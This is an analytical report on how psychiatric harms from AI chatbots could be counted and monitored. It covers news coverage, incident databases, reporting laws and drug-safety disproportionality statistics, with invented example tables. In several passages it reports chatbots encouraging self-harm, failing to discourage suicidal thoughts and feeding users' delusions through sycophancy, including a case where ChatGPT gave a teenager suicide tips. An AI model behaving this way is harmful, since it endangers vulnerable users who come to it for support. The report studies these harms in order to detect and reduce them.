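Journalists select cases by different criteria. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) searched Google News for English and French articles about specific people whose mental health had deteriorated around the time they used a chatbot. The search went back to November 2022, but all 71 articles it found, which covered 36 cases, were published between September 2025 and January 2026. Hudon screened only the first 100 results for each query, so earlier articles may have ranked too low to be included.

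The abstract lists suicide as the most frequent outcome, in 35 of 61 "cases" (57.4%), but the 61 are articles for which the coders recorded an outcome, and there were only 36 cases. The other percentages also count articles, including the 51 of 71 that named ChatGPT and the 19 of 21 about minors that described a death. Hudon states in the methods section that the unit of analysis is the media report, but someone who read only the abstract would conclude that more than half the known cases ended in suicide.

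Counting articles can give a very different result from counting cases. Suppose, for example, that journalists learn of ten cases. One is the suicide of a teenager whose parents sue, which is covered in 11 articles. The other nine are adults who spent time in hospital, with one article each. Suicide is then the subject of 11 of the 20 articles (55%) but only one of the ten cases. Hudon's percentages are not enough to determine how close the real figures are to this pattern. However, the dataset is public and the articles carry case identifiers, so another researcher should be able to recount by case.

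Repeated coverage also makes comparisons between products unreliable. All ten articles about Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented personas, concerned minors, compared with 11 of the 51 about ChatGPT. This could mean that Character.AI is particularly dangerous for teenagers, that it has many teenage users, or that the ten articles covered the same one or two lawsuits.

Blank entries can be as misleading as duplicates. The review reports that 93% of articles mentioned a lawsuit, but this percentage covers only the 45 articles with an entry for legal action, 42 of which mentioned one. If none of the 26 articles without an entry mentioned a lawsuit, the figure falls to 42 of 71, or 59%.

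Even at 59%, lawsuits strongly influence which cases become news. Hudon suggests that litigation gives journalists a ready-made story, identifiable people and documents to quote. Bereaved parents may want publicity, while someone who has recovered from a manic episode and gone back to work may want privacy. This selection probably explains much of the difference in severity between the news articles and the second-hand accounts sent to the Human Line Project. More than half the articles with a recorded outcome described a suicide, compared with four of the 90 second-hand accounts.

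News stories seldom contain enough information to judge a case. More than half the articles gave no information about the person's psychiatric history, only four mentioned another possible explanation, and only one relied mainly on a police or medical report. The articles are most useful as a record of what the chatbot wrote, since 34 of them drew mainly on chat logs or screenshots. Journalists can therefore alert investigators to a kind of harm nobody had thought to look for. But a quoted log is usually an excerpt that a family, lawyer or reporter chose, and an investigator would need the full log.

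### Incident databases built from the news

Two public databases turn news stories into lists of AI incidents. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide what to include. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to classify clusters of articles from a news service. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used both databases to study American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them.

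The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. The researchers removed duplicates and "composite narratives", which are articles about a general problem rather than a single event. This left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

The monitor's software helps explain the difference. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it may treat articles published further apart as separate events. A death can produce a news story in the first week, a lawsuit months later and a feature on chatbot safety the following year, and each may add a new entry to the total.

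One case in one year and three in the next is weak evidence of a rise. If four cases fell at random across two equally risky years, three or more would fall in the second year about 31% of the time.

The AI Incident Database contains fewer duplicates, but a single entry can represent thousands of people. It had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 described individuals, three described safety tests in which no user came to harm, and three were composite narratives. Software estimated that the entries represented two harmful events in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of that increase came from two composite entries, one of them based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. The database's contents also depend on who contributes, and 123 named people had made 84% of all submissions, most of them apparently by sending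 in articles they happened to come across.

A harmful event must pass through several stages before it reaches either database. Someone must notice the harm, connect it with AI and make a record, the record must reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up that report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If N events occur and p₁ to p₆ are the chances of passing each stage, given that the event passed the one before, the expected number of entries is

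N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

If each of the six chances were 0.5, only one event in 64 would appear. If news coverage then raised the chance that people connect a death with a chatbot from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of entries would grow by 80% with no change in harm.

N itself can grow as more people use chatbots, even if each conversation becomes safer. The same study roughly estimated, mainly by applying OpenAI's published percentages to all chatbots, that Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations with an undesirable reply rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from about 60% to 33%. It is a large assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. Still, the estimate shows how incident counts could rise nearly tenfold while total harm less than doubled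 and the average conversation became safer.

An incident database is therefore most useful as a list of cases to investigate. A low count also doesn't show that harms are rare, because slow or private harms are much less likely to get through all six stages than dramatic harms to English-speaking people. For example, news outlets will rarely report a marriage that ends after a year of delusional conversations.

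### Designing an official channel

Unlike a support group or a newspaper, a government can require people to report. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) reviews 21 studies of American reporting systems and compares 11 systems for drugs, vehicles, aircraft and computer security. Designers of such a system must decide which events to include, what each report should contain, who must or may report and how quickly, who can see the reports, and what penalties or protections apply.

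Existing systems make these choices differently. Developers of automated vehicles must report a crash within a day. Under a 2022 American law, operators of critical infrastructure will have 72 hours to report a serious cyberattack after they become aware of it. Pilots who report safety problems to NASA's voluntary scheme get protection from civil liability and from suspension of their flying certificates in return for information they might otherwise hide.

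For AI, Gailmard and colleagues recommend compulsory reports of a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports of everything else. Purely voluntary systems miss many events, partly because a company that discloses a failure risks lawsuits and bad publicity. The duty to report should fall on core developers because they know most about how their systems fail. A broad duty would overwhelm a small agency with trivial or inconsistent reports. A narrow one is easier to comply with and enforce, and the agency can widen it as it learns. Voluntary reports from users and from businesses that build on the models would cover other events, with confidentiality or some legal protection to encourage honesty.

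This division makes sense for failures that the developer can observe. With psychological harm, however, the developer has the conversation but seldom learns that the user was hospitalized, while the psychiatrist knows about the admission but may never see the conversation. If only developers had to report, they would mostly report cases they had already heard about from lawyers and journalists. The FDA's rules for medical devices place duties on the facilities that use devices as well as on manufacturers and importers. A chatbot scheme could likewise ask psychiatric hospitals to report admissions in which chatbot use seemed relevant.

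How many cases the duty would capture also depends on what counts as severe. If it covered only deaths and hospital admissions, it would have captured at most 43 of the Human Line Project's 185 cases. The rest, including most of the broken relationships and lost jobs, would be reported only voluntarily. That may be acceptable at first, because deaths and admissions are easier to verify, but an agency should not assume that the compulsory reports cover all the harm.

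Legal protection is harder to settle. Gailmard and colleagues would protect companies that report promptly, unless the companies were wilfully negligent. Families who are suing a chatbot company would probably object if reporting reduced its liability. A narrower rule could prevent courts from treating a report as an admission of fault but still let them consider the underlying facts.

### Reporting duties in late 2026

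Several laws already require some form of reporting, but none creates a general public register of psychological harm from chatbots.

| Scheme | Who reports to whom | Content | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, first reports due from July 2027 | Companion-chatbot operators to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Number of crisis referrals, and safety protocols | Bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help; some game characters and voice assistants |
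| California's SB 1119, from July 2027 | Any third party to the operator | Incidents involving a risk to a child | Harm to adults; chatbots whose operators exclude children |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems to national authorities | Serious incidents | Ordinary general-purpose chatbots |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of "systemic-risk" models to the EU AI Office | Serious incidents | Less capable models; companies that only deploy another firm's model |
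| FDA device reporting | Manufacturers, importers and user facilities to the FDA; patients and clinicians may also report | Harm involving medical devices | Chatbots that are not medical devices |
| Britain's Yellow Card scheme | Patients, clinicians and companies to the MHRA | Suspected harm from medicines and medical devices | General-purpose chatbots |

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. On a plain reading, this includes ChatGPT, since people do not use it only for productivity or technical help. A company could still argue that its product is only a work tool. The California Broadband & Video Association, however, has complained that the definition is too broad, according to a 2026 bill analysis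 from the California State Assembly.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. This number is a poor measure of harm because it will rise if a company gains users or gets better at detecting suicidal messages. It also omits suicidal users whom the chatbot fails to recognise, so the worst chatbot could have the lowest count. Delusions and mania will not be counted unless the user also mentions suicide or self-harm. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft that would have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts arose, whether the user expressed them or the chatbot prompted them, and to undergo regular outside audits. The enacted law contains neither requirement.

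California added SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, in September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after receiving tips from ChatGPT, and that OpenAI supported it. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that allow child users must give third parties a public way to report child-safety incidents. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records in usable form for at least three years. Without this requirement, investigators could lose the best evidence in the case.

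However, the incident reports go to the company. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required the state's Attorney General to set up a public complaint channel by January 2028. Under the enacted provision, a company could receive 50 similar reports about one model while each family believed its case was unique. The law also requires independent audits, and the Attorney General will publish an annual report on them from 2028, but the audits check compliance and do not count cases.

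Two other state laws apply to a handful of leading developers and cover much rarer events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. One user's psychosis would not qualify, and neither law requires companies to publish their reports.

The European duties are broader as written, but Article 73 will have little to apply to until the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also classifies a system as high-risk by its intended use, such as recruitment or policing, so a general-purpose chatbot does not qualify merely because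 users confide in it.

Article 55 matters more for chatbots because it covers the most capable general-purpose models. It places the reporting duty on the model's provider, so the operator of a companion app that runs on another company's model has no duty under it, even though the operator is more likely to hear from a distressed family. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* also criticises the Act's definition of a serious incident for excluding many harms that most people would call serious. Reports under the two articles go to different authorities, and neither has to combine or publish them, so someone looking for a pattern across several chatbots would have no common dataset to search.

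US device-reporting rules apply only to products that are legally medical devices. Companies sell ChatGPT and its competitors as general-purpose tools, so the rules do not require anyone to report when a user becomes delusional. Gailmard and colleagues recommend reporting AI failures in medical devices through the FDA's existing systems. This would help with faulty diagnostic software but would leave out the chatbots in nearly all the published cases.

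Britain has a similar gap. Reiter notes that harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices must be reported there, but found no comparable requirement for chatbots in April 2026. Reiter suggests extending existing product-safety systems to cover them. Au Yeung and colleagues want the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme adapted to chatbot harms, and argue that recognising AI-associated psychosis as a clinical condition could help the agency begin logging them. The agency could start without that recognition, but it would need the chatbot's company to identify the model version and, with the user's consent, supply the conversation.

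## Calculating whether a harm is reported unusually often for one chatbot

If Britain's Yellow Card scheme began taking chatbot reports, its analysts might find that 90 of the 600 reports about one product, or 15%, described delusions. They could then check whether delusions make up a smaller share of reports about other products. Drug-safety staff call this disproportionality analysis. It would not show how often the product's users experience delusions, because the analysts would not know how many people use it or how many harmed users never report. According to *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025), a few organisations began using the method for routine screening in the late 1990s, and it is now widespread.

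Analysts use the reports on all the other drugs in place of a proper control group. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) explain in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* that a drug database covers only people who took some drug, so analysts cannot look up how often the harm occurs in people who took none.

### The two-by-two table

In this invented example, a database holds 2,000 reports. Each report may name chatbot A, describe delusions, do both, or do neither.

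| | Delusions | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 90 (a) | 510 (b) | 600 |
| All other chatbots | 70 (c) | 1,330 (d) | 1,400 |
| Total | 160 | 1,840 | 2,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of A's reports that describe delusions by the same share for the other chatbots:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = (90 / 600) / (70 / 1,400) = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.0

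The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares. The odds that a report on A describes delusions are 90 to 510, and for the others they are 70 to 1,330:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (90 × 1,330) / (510 × 70) = 3.35

Chance affects all four counts, so analysts add a 95% interval:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm and exp is its inverse. The square root is the standard error of ln(ROR), and 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean cover 95% of a normal distribution. The standard error is 0.168, and the interval runs from 2.41 to 4.66. The two delusion counts contribute about 90% of the sum under the square root, so collecting thousands more reports of other harms would barely narrow the interval.

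The PRR depends on the direction in which it is calculated, which matters when comparing studies. Tan and colleagues start from the harm, dividing the share of delusion reports that name A by the share of other reports that do. This gives 2.03 on the same table. The ROR is 3.35 in either direction.

The information component (IC) compares the observed count with an expected one. Delusions appear in 160 of the 2,000 reports, or 8%. If they had nothing to do with which chatbot people used, about 8% of A's 600 reports would describe them:

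E = (a + b)(a + c) / (a + b + c + d) = 600 × 160 / 2,000 = 48

The IC is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected reports, so 0 means no excess, 1 means twice the expected number and 2 means four times. With 90 reports observed and 48 expected, the IC is 0.91, or 0.90 after a small correction. The ratio is about 1.9, well below the PRR of 3.0, because A's own 90 reports are among the 160 used to calculate the expected number.

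### Steadying small counts

If a new chatbot receives one report of delusions when the calculation predicts 0.1, the raw ratio of observed to expected reports is 10. The ratio would also be 10 for 100 reports against an expected 10, but one mistaken report from a relative could have produced the first result.

The usual correction adds one half to both the observed and the expected count. The first ratio falls from 10 to 1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5, while the second only falls to 100.5 / 10.5 = 9.6. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It is Bayesian because it starts from a prior assumption that product and harm are unrelated, which the data must outweigh. This assumption dominates the result when there are only a handful of reports but hardly affects it when there are a hundred. Oracle's *Information Component computations*, the manual for a commercial signal-detection program, gives formulas for the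 corrected IC and its interval, which produce 0.90 for chatbot A, with limits of 0.55 and 1.15. According to the documentation for pvda, a free statistics package, the lower limit of the package's 95% interval cannot rise above 0 with this correction until there are more than three reports.

The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) uses the database to set the strength of the correction. The analyst first calculates an expected count E for every pair of product and harm. The analyst assumes that each pair has an underlying ratio λ and that its observed count varies by chance around λ × E. A program then fits one distribution, a mixture of two gamma distributions, to the λ values of all the pairs, which shows how common large ratios are in that database. Combining this distribution with a pair's own count gives an updated distribution of λ for that pair, and the EBGM is its geometric mean.

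openEBGM (2026), the guide to a free program for these calculations, works through American complaints about products such as food supplements. One complaint described acute psychosis after a chewable tablet containing a kratom compound. The expected count was 0.00036, so the raw ratio was 2,776. The EBGM was 1.27, with a 90% interval from 0.50 to 3.31, which is no evidence of anything. For kratom and dependence there were 19 reports against 1.4 expected, and the EBGM stayed high at 10.06.

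The invented table is too small for calculating an EBGM, because the method needs many products and many harms to fit the distribution. Even a database covering a dozen chatbots and five kinds of harm would have only 60 chatbot-harm pairs, so the simpler IC correction would be safer at first.

### Common thresholds

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the thresholds that analysts use most often.

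| Measure | Usual threshold | Chatbot A |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and at least 3 reports | 3.0, chi-square about 56, 90 reports |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, with at least 3 (sometimes 5) reports | Lower limit 2.41 |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | Lower limit 0.55 |
| EBGM | Lower 90% limit of at least 2 | Needs a larger table |

Chi-square measures how far the four counts are from those expected if product and harm were unrelated. Chatbot A passes every test that applies. Cutroneo and colleagues call such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting" to distinguish it from a full signal, which also requires someone to have read the cases and found a link plausible.

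These cut-offs are conventions, and the openEBGM guide describes its value of 2 as arbitrary. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (Liang, 2025), a study of drug-related muscle breakdown, required more than 100 reports per drug. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison across several databases in which the choice of threshold often mattered more than the choice of formula.

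In their own test on 69 new drugs, the standard IC flagged half of 2,337 side effects before they reached the official label. Judging by the published scores, it also flagged about a quarter of the drug-event pairs that the test counted as non-reactions. A version that also used information from medically similar terms found 57% of the side effects, on average five months sooner, but raised more false alarms. This approach could suit chatbot reports, where different coders may record the same symptom as "delusion" or "paranoia".

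### No rate, no ranking, no cause

The 15% for chatbot A is a share of reports, not of users. If A has 100 million users and the other chatbots have 10 million combined, A has 0.9 delusion reports per million users and the others have 7, but the PRR is still 3.0. The per-user figures would also be hard to trust, because users of one product may be much more willing to report than users of another.

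For the same reason, an ROR of 6 for one chatbot and 3 for another would not mean that the first is more dangerous, let alone twice as dangerous. Cutroneo and colleagues advise against comparing drugs in this way because it requires equal reporting rates for both drugs, which nobody can demonstrate. Fusaroli and colleagues add that statistical adjustment does not turn a disproportionality measure into a relative risk.

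A very large ratio may also occur when the drug did not cause the harm. In the WHO's global database, Fusaroli and colleagues found 1,707 reports of hereditary angioedema, an inherited swelling disorder, for the drug lanadelumab, when only 0.6 were expected. Doctors prescribe lanadelumab only for that disorder, and the reason for treatment had been recorded as a side effect. A chatbot designed to support people with psychosis would collect reports of delusions for much the same reason.

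An unremarkable ratio also does not rule out a harm. The asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight, slightly fewer than the 37 expected. Reviewers in Uppsala still identified a signal in 2009 from 16 cases in eight countries. In four cases the reaction went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it returned when the patient took it again.

Researchers often ignore these limits. Cutroneo and colleagues describe a review of 100 randomly chosen disproportionality studies, in which 63% of the abstracts contained overstatement or misleading reporting and 40% of the studies used causal language in the abstract or conclusion.

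The overstatement spreads when other researchers cite the work. In *Are Causal Statements Reported in Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses [...] Exaggerated in Related Citations?*, Bernardeau, Revol and colleagues (2025) took the 30 such studies that had attracted the most public attention and read 622 papers that cited them. Of those papers, 45.8% stated flatly that the drug caused the harm or raised its risk. The estimated share was 30% when the original abstract was cautiously worded and 56% when it was not. Of the 30 original abstracts, 27 mentioned no limitations.

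Free data and easy formulas have made the problem larger. Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025) reports that the number of papers mining the FDA's database rose from about 100 in 2021 to 600 in 2024. The journal *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* stopped considering such papers unless it had invited them. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist in Grenoble, gave the example of a paper that presented pulmonary hypertension as a side effect of sildenafil, which doctors prescribe to treat that condition. But Khouri also estimates that perhaps 60 to 70% of changes to drug labels after marketing come from databases like this one, and he cites a suspected link between the diabetes drug pioglitazone and bladder cancer that later studies supported.

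Specialists have since written a reporting guideline, READUS-PV. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a response to poor transparency and misinterpretation. Anyone publishing on chatbots could adopt it with few changes. Authors who follow it state in the abstract that the analysis only generates or refines a hypothesis, which would make it harder to report the invented table as "three times the risk".

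### Other chatbots, other apps or an older version

The second row of the table determines what the ratio measures. If that row contains reports about other chatbots, the ratio can show whether a harm makes up a larger share of reports for A than for its competitors, but it cannot detect a harm they all share. For example, if sycophancy caused delusions equally often in users of every chatbot, and delusions made up 15% of each chatbot's reports, the PRR would be 1.0 no matter how many users developed delusions.

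A wider comparison with social media, games and search engines could reveal a harm that chatbots share, provided that the same scheme collected reports on all of them using the same form. But people who talk to a companion app every night may already be lonelier or more unwell than people who play a puzzle game, which is another case of confounding by indication. Diabetes itself causes strokes, which can make insulin look responsible for them. Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of stroke with insulin against 114 expected, but among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, they found 81 against 166 expected.

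Comparing a chatbot with its earlier version keeps the brand and much of the user base the same. A similar comparison was possible for Levothyrox, a French thyroid medicine whose maker introduced a new formula in March 2017. News media began reporting a rise in complaints that July. *AI-based Approach for Safety Signals Detection from Social Networks* (2022) counted phrases on a patient forum and found "side effects" 8 times in 2016, 183 times in 2017 and 14 times in 2019. It concludes that early signs were detectable from May 2017. But the main peak ran from August to the following January, after the coverage had started, so some of it may reflect publicity. Comparisons between chatbot versions have the same weakness, because a new model comes out at the same time as news about it.

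Cutroneo and colleagues recommend comparing against the whole database first and using narrower comparisons as checks. For chatbots, a sensible order would be all products, then other chatbots of the same type (general-purpose or companion), then the chatbot's own previous version. A result that appears in only one of the three comparisons needs an explanation before anyone acts on it.

### What goes into "other harms"

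Drug databases record everything from rashes to heart attacks, so the "other harms" column is broad. If a chatbot reporting scheme accepted only psychological harms, that column would contain harms such as dependence, isolation and suicidal crises. The PRR would then measure whether delusions make up an unusually large share of the psychological harms reported for chatbot A. A chatbot that doubled all of these harms, delusions included, would have a PRR of 1.

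The PRR for delusions could also rise because the chatbot improved in other ways, even if no more users became deluded. If chatbot A's maker made it less addictive and half of the 510 reports of other harms disappeared, delusions would account for 90 of 345 reports, and the PRR would rise from 3.0 to 5.2.

Including every kind of complaint creates the opposite problem. If the scheme merged its data with 10,000 complaints about other chatbots' billing errors and lost passwords, delusions would make up only 70 of the other chatbots' 11,400 reports, and the PRR would rise to 24. Fusaroli and colleagues call this background dilution. A workable column would contain a fixed list of harms that a chatbot could plausibly cause, such as bad medical advice, harassment, privacy breaches, dependence and self-harm, collected in the same way for every product. Analysts could then repeat the calculation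 with a shorter and a longer list.

Restricting the table to severe cases, as analysts might do if the law required companies to report only those, can hide a real effect. The cancer drug pembrolizumab is known to damage the heart, and the full database contains 359 reports of heart failure for it, compared with 152 expected. Among serious reports alone, there are 261, compared with 291 expected. Cancer patients are frail, so many of their milder side effects also count as serious and add to the "other" column. If one chatbot attracted especially vulnerable users, who end up in hospital for many reasons, a table of hospital admissions could hide an excess of delusions among them in the same way.

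### Silent updates and people who use several chatbots

Pooling reports from all versions of a chatbot can hide a problem with one version. For example, a chatbot might have 400 reports in a year, of which 20 (5%) describe delusions, the same share as for its competitors. If 40 of those reports came from a two-week period under a faulty update, and 10 of the 40 described delusions, the share is 25% for that update and under 3% for the rest of the year.

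Analysts have found similar patterns in drug reports. The antibiotic ceftriaxone has fewer reports of hepatitis than expected overall (297, with 350 expected), but more among people aged 75 to 86 (58, with 34 expected).

The date of use may not be enough to assign a report to a version, because companies try new versions on a small number of users before general release. Splitting reports by version also produces more false signals. With twenty versions and five harms, there are 100 comparisons, and the lower 95% limit will exceed 1 by chance alone in two or three of them. An analyst who splits by version should therefore decide in advance which updates to examine, or use a stricter interval.

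When people use several chatbots, a harm caused by one may be reported unusually often for another. A similar problem occurs when people take two medicines at once. Cough is reported more often than expected with the blood-pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide (512 reports against an expected 455) because doctors often prescribe it alongside ACE inhibitors, which cause coughing. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed every report that mentioned an ACE inhibitor, the excess disappeared.

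Counting only the product that the reporter blames most is simple but can mislead. Liang did this for drugs and obtained an adjusted ROR of 174 for gemfibrozil, a cholesterol drug, probably in large part because many of those patients were also taking a statin. For chatbots, this method would skew the counts toward whichever product is best known. It would be better to record every chatbot each person used and how heavily. In the table for chatbot A, each report that names A would go in the first row and every other report in the second, so that no report counts twice. Repeating the calculation without people who used several chatbots would show how much they affect the result, but it could not rule out that the combination caused the harm.

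The reports counted in each row must also describe separate events. The cancer drug docetaxel once appeared strongly linked to anhedonia, a loss of pleasure, with 886 reports when 101 were expected. Of those reports, 95% listed the same seven complaints, and the most likely source was a single court case. Without the cluster, there were 67 reports when 97 were expected. A support group's form with a checklist of harms could produce similar near-identical reports.

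### When one product hides another

Heavy reporting of a harm for one product can hide a signal for another, which drug-safety researchers call masking. Suppose the 1,400 reports on other chatbots in the invented table include 200 on chatbot B, of which 20 describe delusions. B's share is 10%, double the average for chatbots other than A. But the comparison row in a table for B includes A's reports, which raise the comparison share and can hide B's excess.

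| | B: delusions / reports | Comparison: delusions / reports | PRR | ROR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A left in the comparison | 20 / 200 | 140 / 1,800 | 1.3 | 1.32 (0.80 to 2.16) |
| A removed | 20 / 200 | 50 / 1,200 | 2.4 | 2.56 (1.49 to 4.39) |
| A left in, with 200 more delusion reports | 20 / 200 | 340 / 2,000 | 0.6 | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.87) |

B shows no signal when A is included in the comparison, but it exceeds the usual signal thresholds when A is removed. In the last row, a lawsuit has prompted 200 more delusion reports about A, which makes B look safer than average even though nothing about B has changed. Cutroneo and colleagues warn against reading a low ratio as evidence of protection.

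One harm can also mask another within the same product. Suppose 30 of A's 600 reports describe mania, compared with 35 of 1,400 for the other chatbots, giving a PRR of 2.0. If A then receives 600 reports of suicidal crises, mania's share falls to 30 of 1,200 and the PRR drops to 1.0.

Heavy reporting of a harm for one group of drugs has delayed the detection of real signals for others. Statins are a well-known cause of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle, and account for 43% of all reports of it in the WHO's database. These reports raised the expected count for every other drug, so the antidepressant venlafaxine stood out only from 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues repeated the calculation without the statin reports, venlafaxine's signal appeared in the data for 2003.

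Narrowing the comparison can make masking worse. Tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, has 70 reports of anaemia in the whole database, against 23 expected. Among leukaemia patients, it has 33 reports against 36 expected, partly because many other leukaemia drugs are also linked to anaemia. Comparing a companion app only with other companion apps carries the same risk. ChatGPT is likely to be the main source of masking in any chatbot database because it accounts for most published cases, so analysts should run every table for a smaller product both with and without ChatGPT's reports.

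### Why no such analysis exists for chatbots

No disproportionality analysis of chatbot harms appears to have been published by early December 2026. An article in Psychiatric Times (2025) noted that nobody had monitored these harms systematically. The closest work since then has counted incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, for example, tracks how many entries on chatbots and self-harm appear each year but does not compare products against a baseline of other harms.

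Existing collections of AI incidents are too small and too selective for this calculation. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice (2026)* assembled 1,331 incidents involving children and all kinds of AI: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The FDA's drug database, by comparison, held 31.8 million records in 2025. The number of incidents alone would not rule out a rough attempt, since Cutroneo and colleagues put the lower end for a small drug database at about 500 reports. But if the incidents were spread over several chatbots and a dozen harms, most combinations of chatbot and harm would have a few incidents or none.

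News coverage is also a poor source for the "other harms" column, because it seldom includes the ordinary complaints that should make up the background, such as a month of bad sleep or a wrong answer about a rash.

The 185 support-group accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed could in principle be sorted by chatbot and harm. But there are too few for a reliable ratio, and any ratio would compare one chatbot's worst cases with another's.

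A reporting scheme could collect the missing comparison reports if its designers planned for it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices that designers must make, including which types of incident to accept and whether harm must have occurred. A scheme limited to deaths and hospital admissions would leave out most of the comparison reports, which would then have to come from voluntary reports of milder harms. Companies' complaint records could help compare versions of a chatbot, but each company has records only for its own products, so a regulator would need records from several companies, in a common format, to compare their chatbots.

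## Telling real increases from reports prompted by publicity

In the invented table of 2,000 reports, chatbot A has 90 reports of delusions and an ROR of 3.35. Suppose 60 of those people reported only because they had seen a news story about A and delusions. Without their reports, A would have 30 reports of delusions and 510 of other harms. The ROR would fall to 1.12, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.73, and would no longer count as a signal.

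Drug-safety staff use the terms stimulated reporting and notoriety bias for when publicity, a warning or a lawsuit brings in more reports of a harm that has become no more common. This distorts the ROR only when the increase is uneven across both products and harms. If the story had tripled reports of delusions for every chatbot, A's would have risen from 30 to 90 and the others' from 70 to 210, and the ROR would still be 1.12. A story that tripled reports of every harm for A alone would also leave it at 1.12. But news coverage usually concerns one product and one harm, and the chatbot stories have mostly been about ChatGPT.

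### How much publicity raises reporting

In 2017, New Zealand's medicines-funding agency moved 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the side-effect reports that followed. The national monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports a month in the five months before any coverage, 25.5 around three newspaper articles in early 2018, and 79 from September to December, when the country's most-watched news programme ran four items on the switch. Patients described suicidal thoughts on air, and reports of that symptom rose from 0.4 to 24 a month.

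The agency maintained that the old and new medicines were pharmaceutically identical. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect notice ordinary symptoms and blame the drug. If they are right, publicity changed how patients felt as well as what they reported.

Studies of many drugs at once have found much weaker effects. *Stimulated reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 drugs that had been the subject of FDA safety alerts. Reports rose by at least 1% after 21 of the real alerts, but also after 25 "sham alerts", dates the researchers had picked at random. Over a longer period, reports rose after 24 real and 28 sham alerts. Since increases followed more sham alerts than real ones, the increases after about one real alert in five can't be attributed to the alerts.

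*Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?* (2020) examined 412,901 reports on 28 groups of drugs that lawyers had targeted in advertisements, and found no significant association between reporting and the volume of advertising. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) followed 11 medicines that European regulators had put on a public watch list. Reports did not jump immediately for any of them, but reporting rose gradually afterwards.

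An average near zero can include large exceptions. The supplement to Hoffman and colleagues' study of FDA alerts lists drugs for which reports of the harm named in the alert rose sharply. Most of these harms were heart and blood-vessel problems, but one was suicidality and another was anger and hostility. Press coverage of chatbot harms also features identifiable people and frightening stories, which makes it more like the New Zealand broadcasts than a regulator's notice to doctors.

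### The Weber and ripple effects

The Weber effect is the tendency of reports about a drug to peak in the early years after its launch and then decline. Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015), in *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, put the typical peak at one to two years. The usual explanation is that doctors watch a new drug closely and lose interest once its side effects are familiar.

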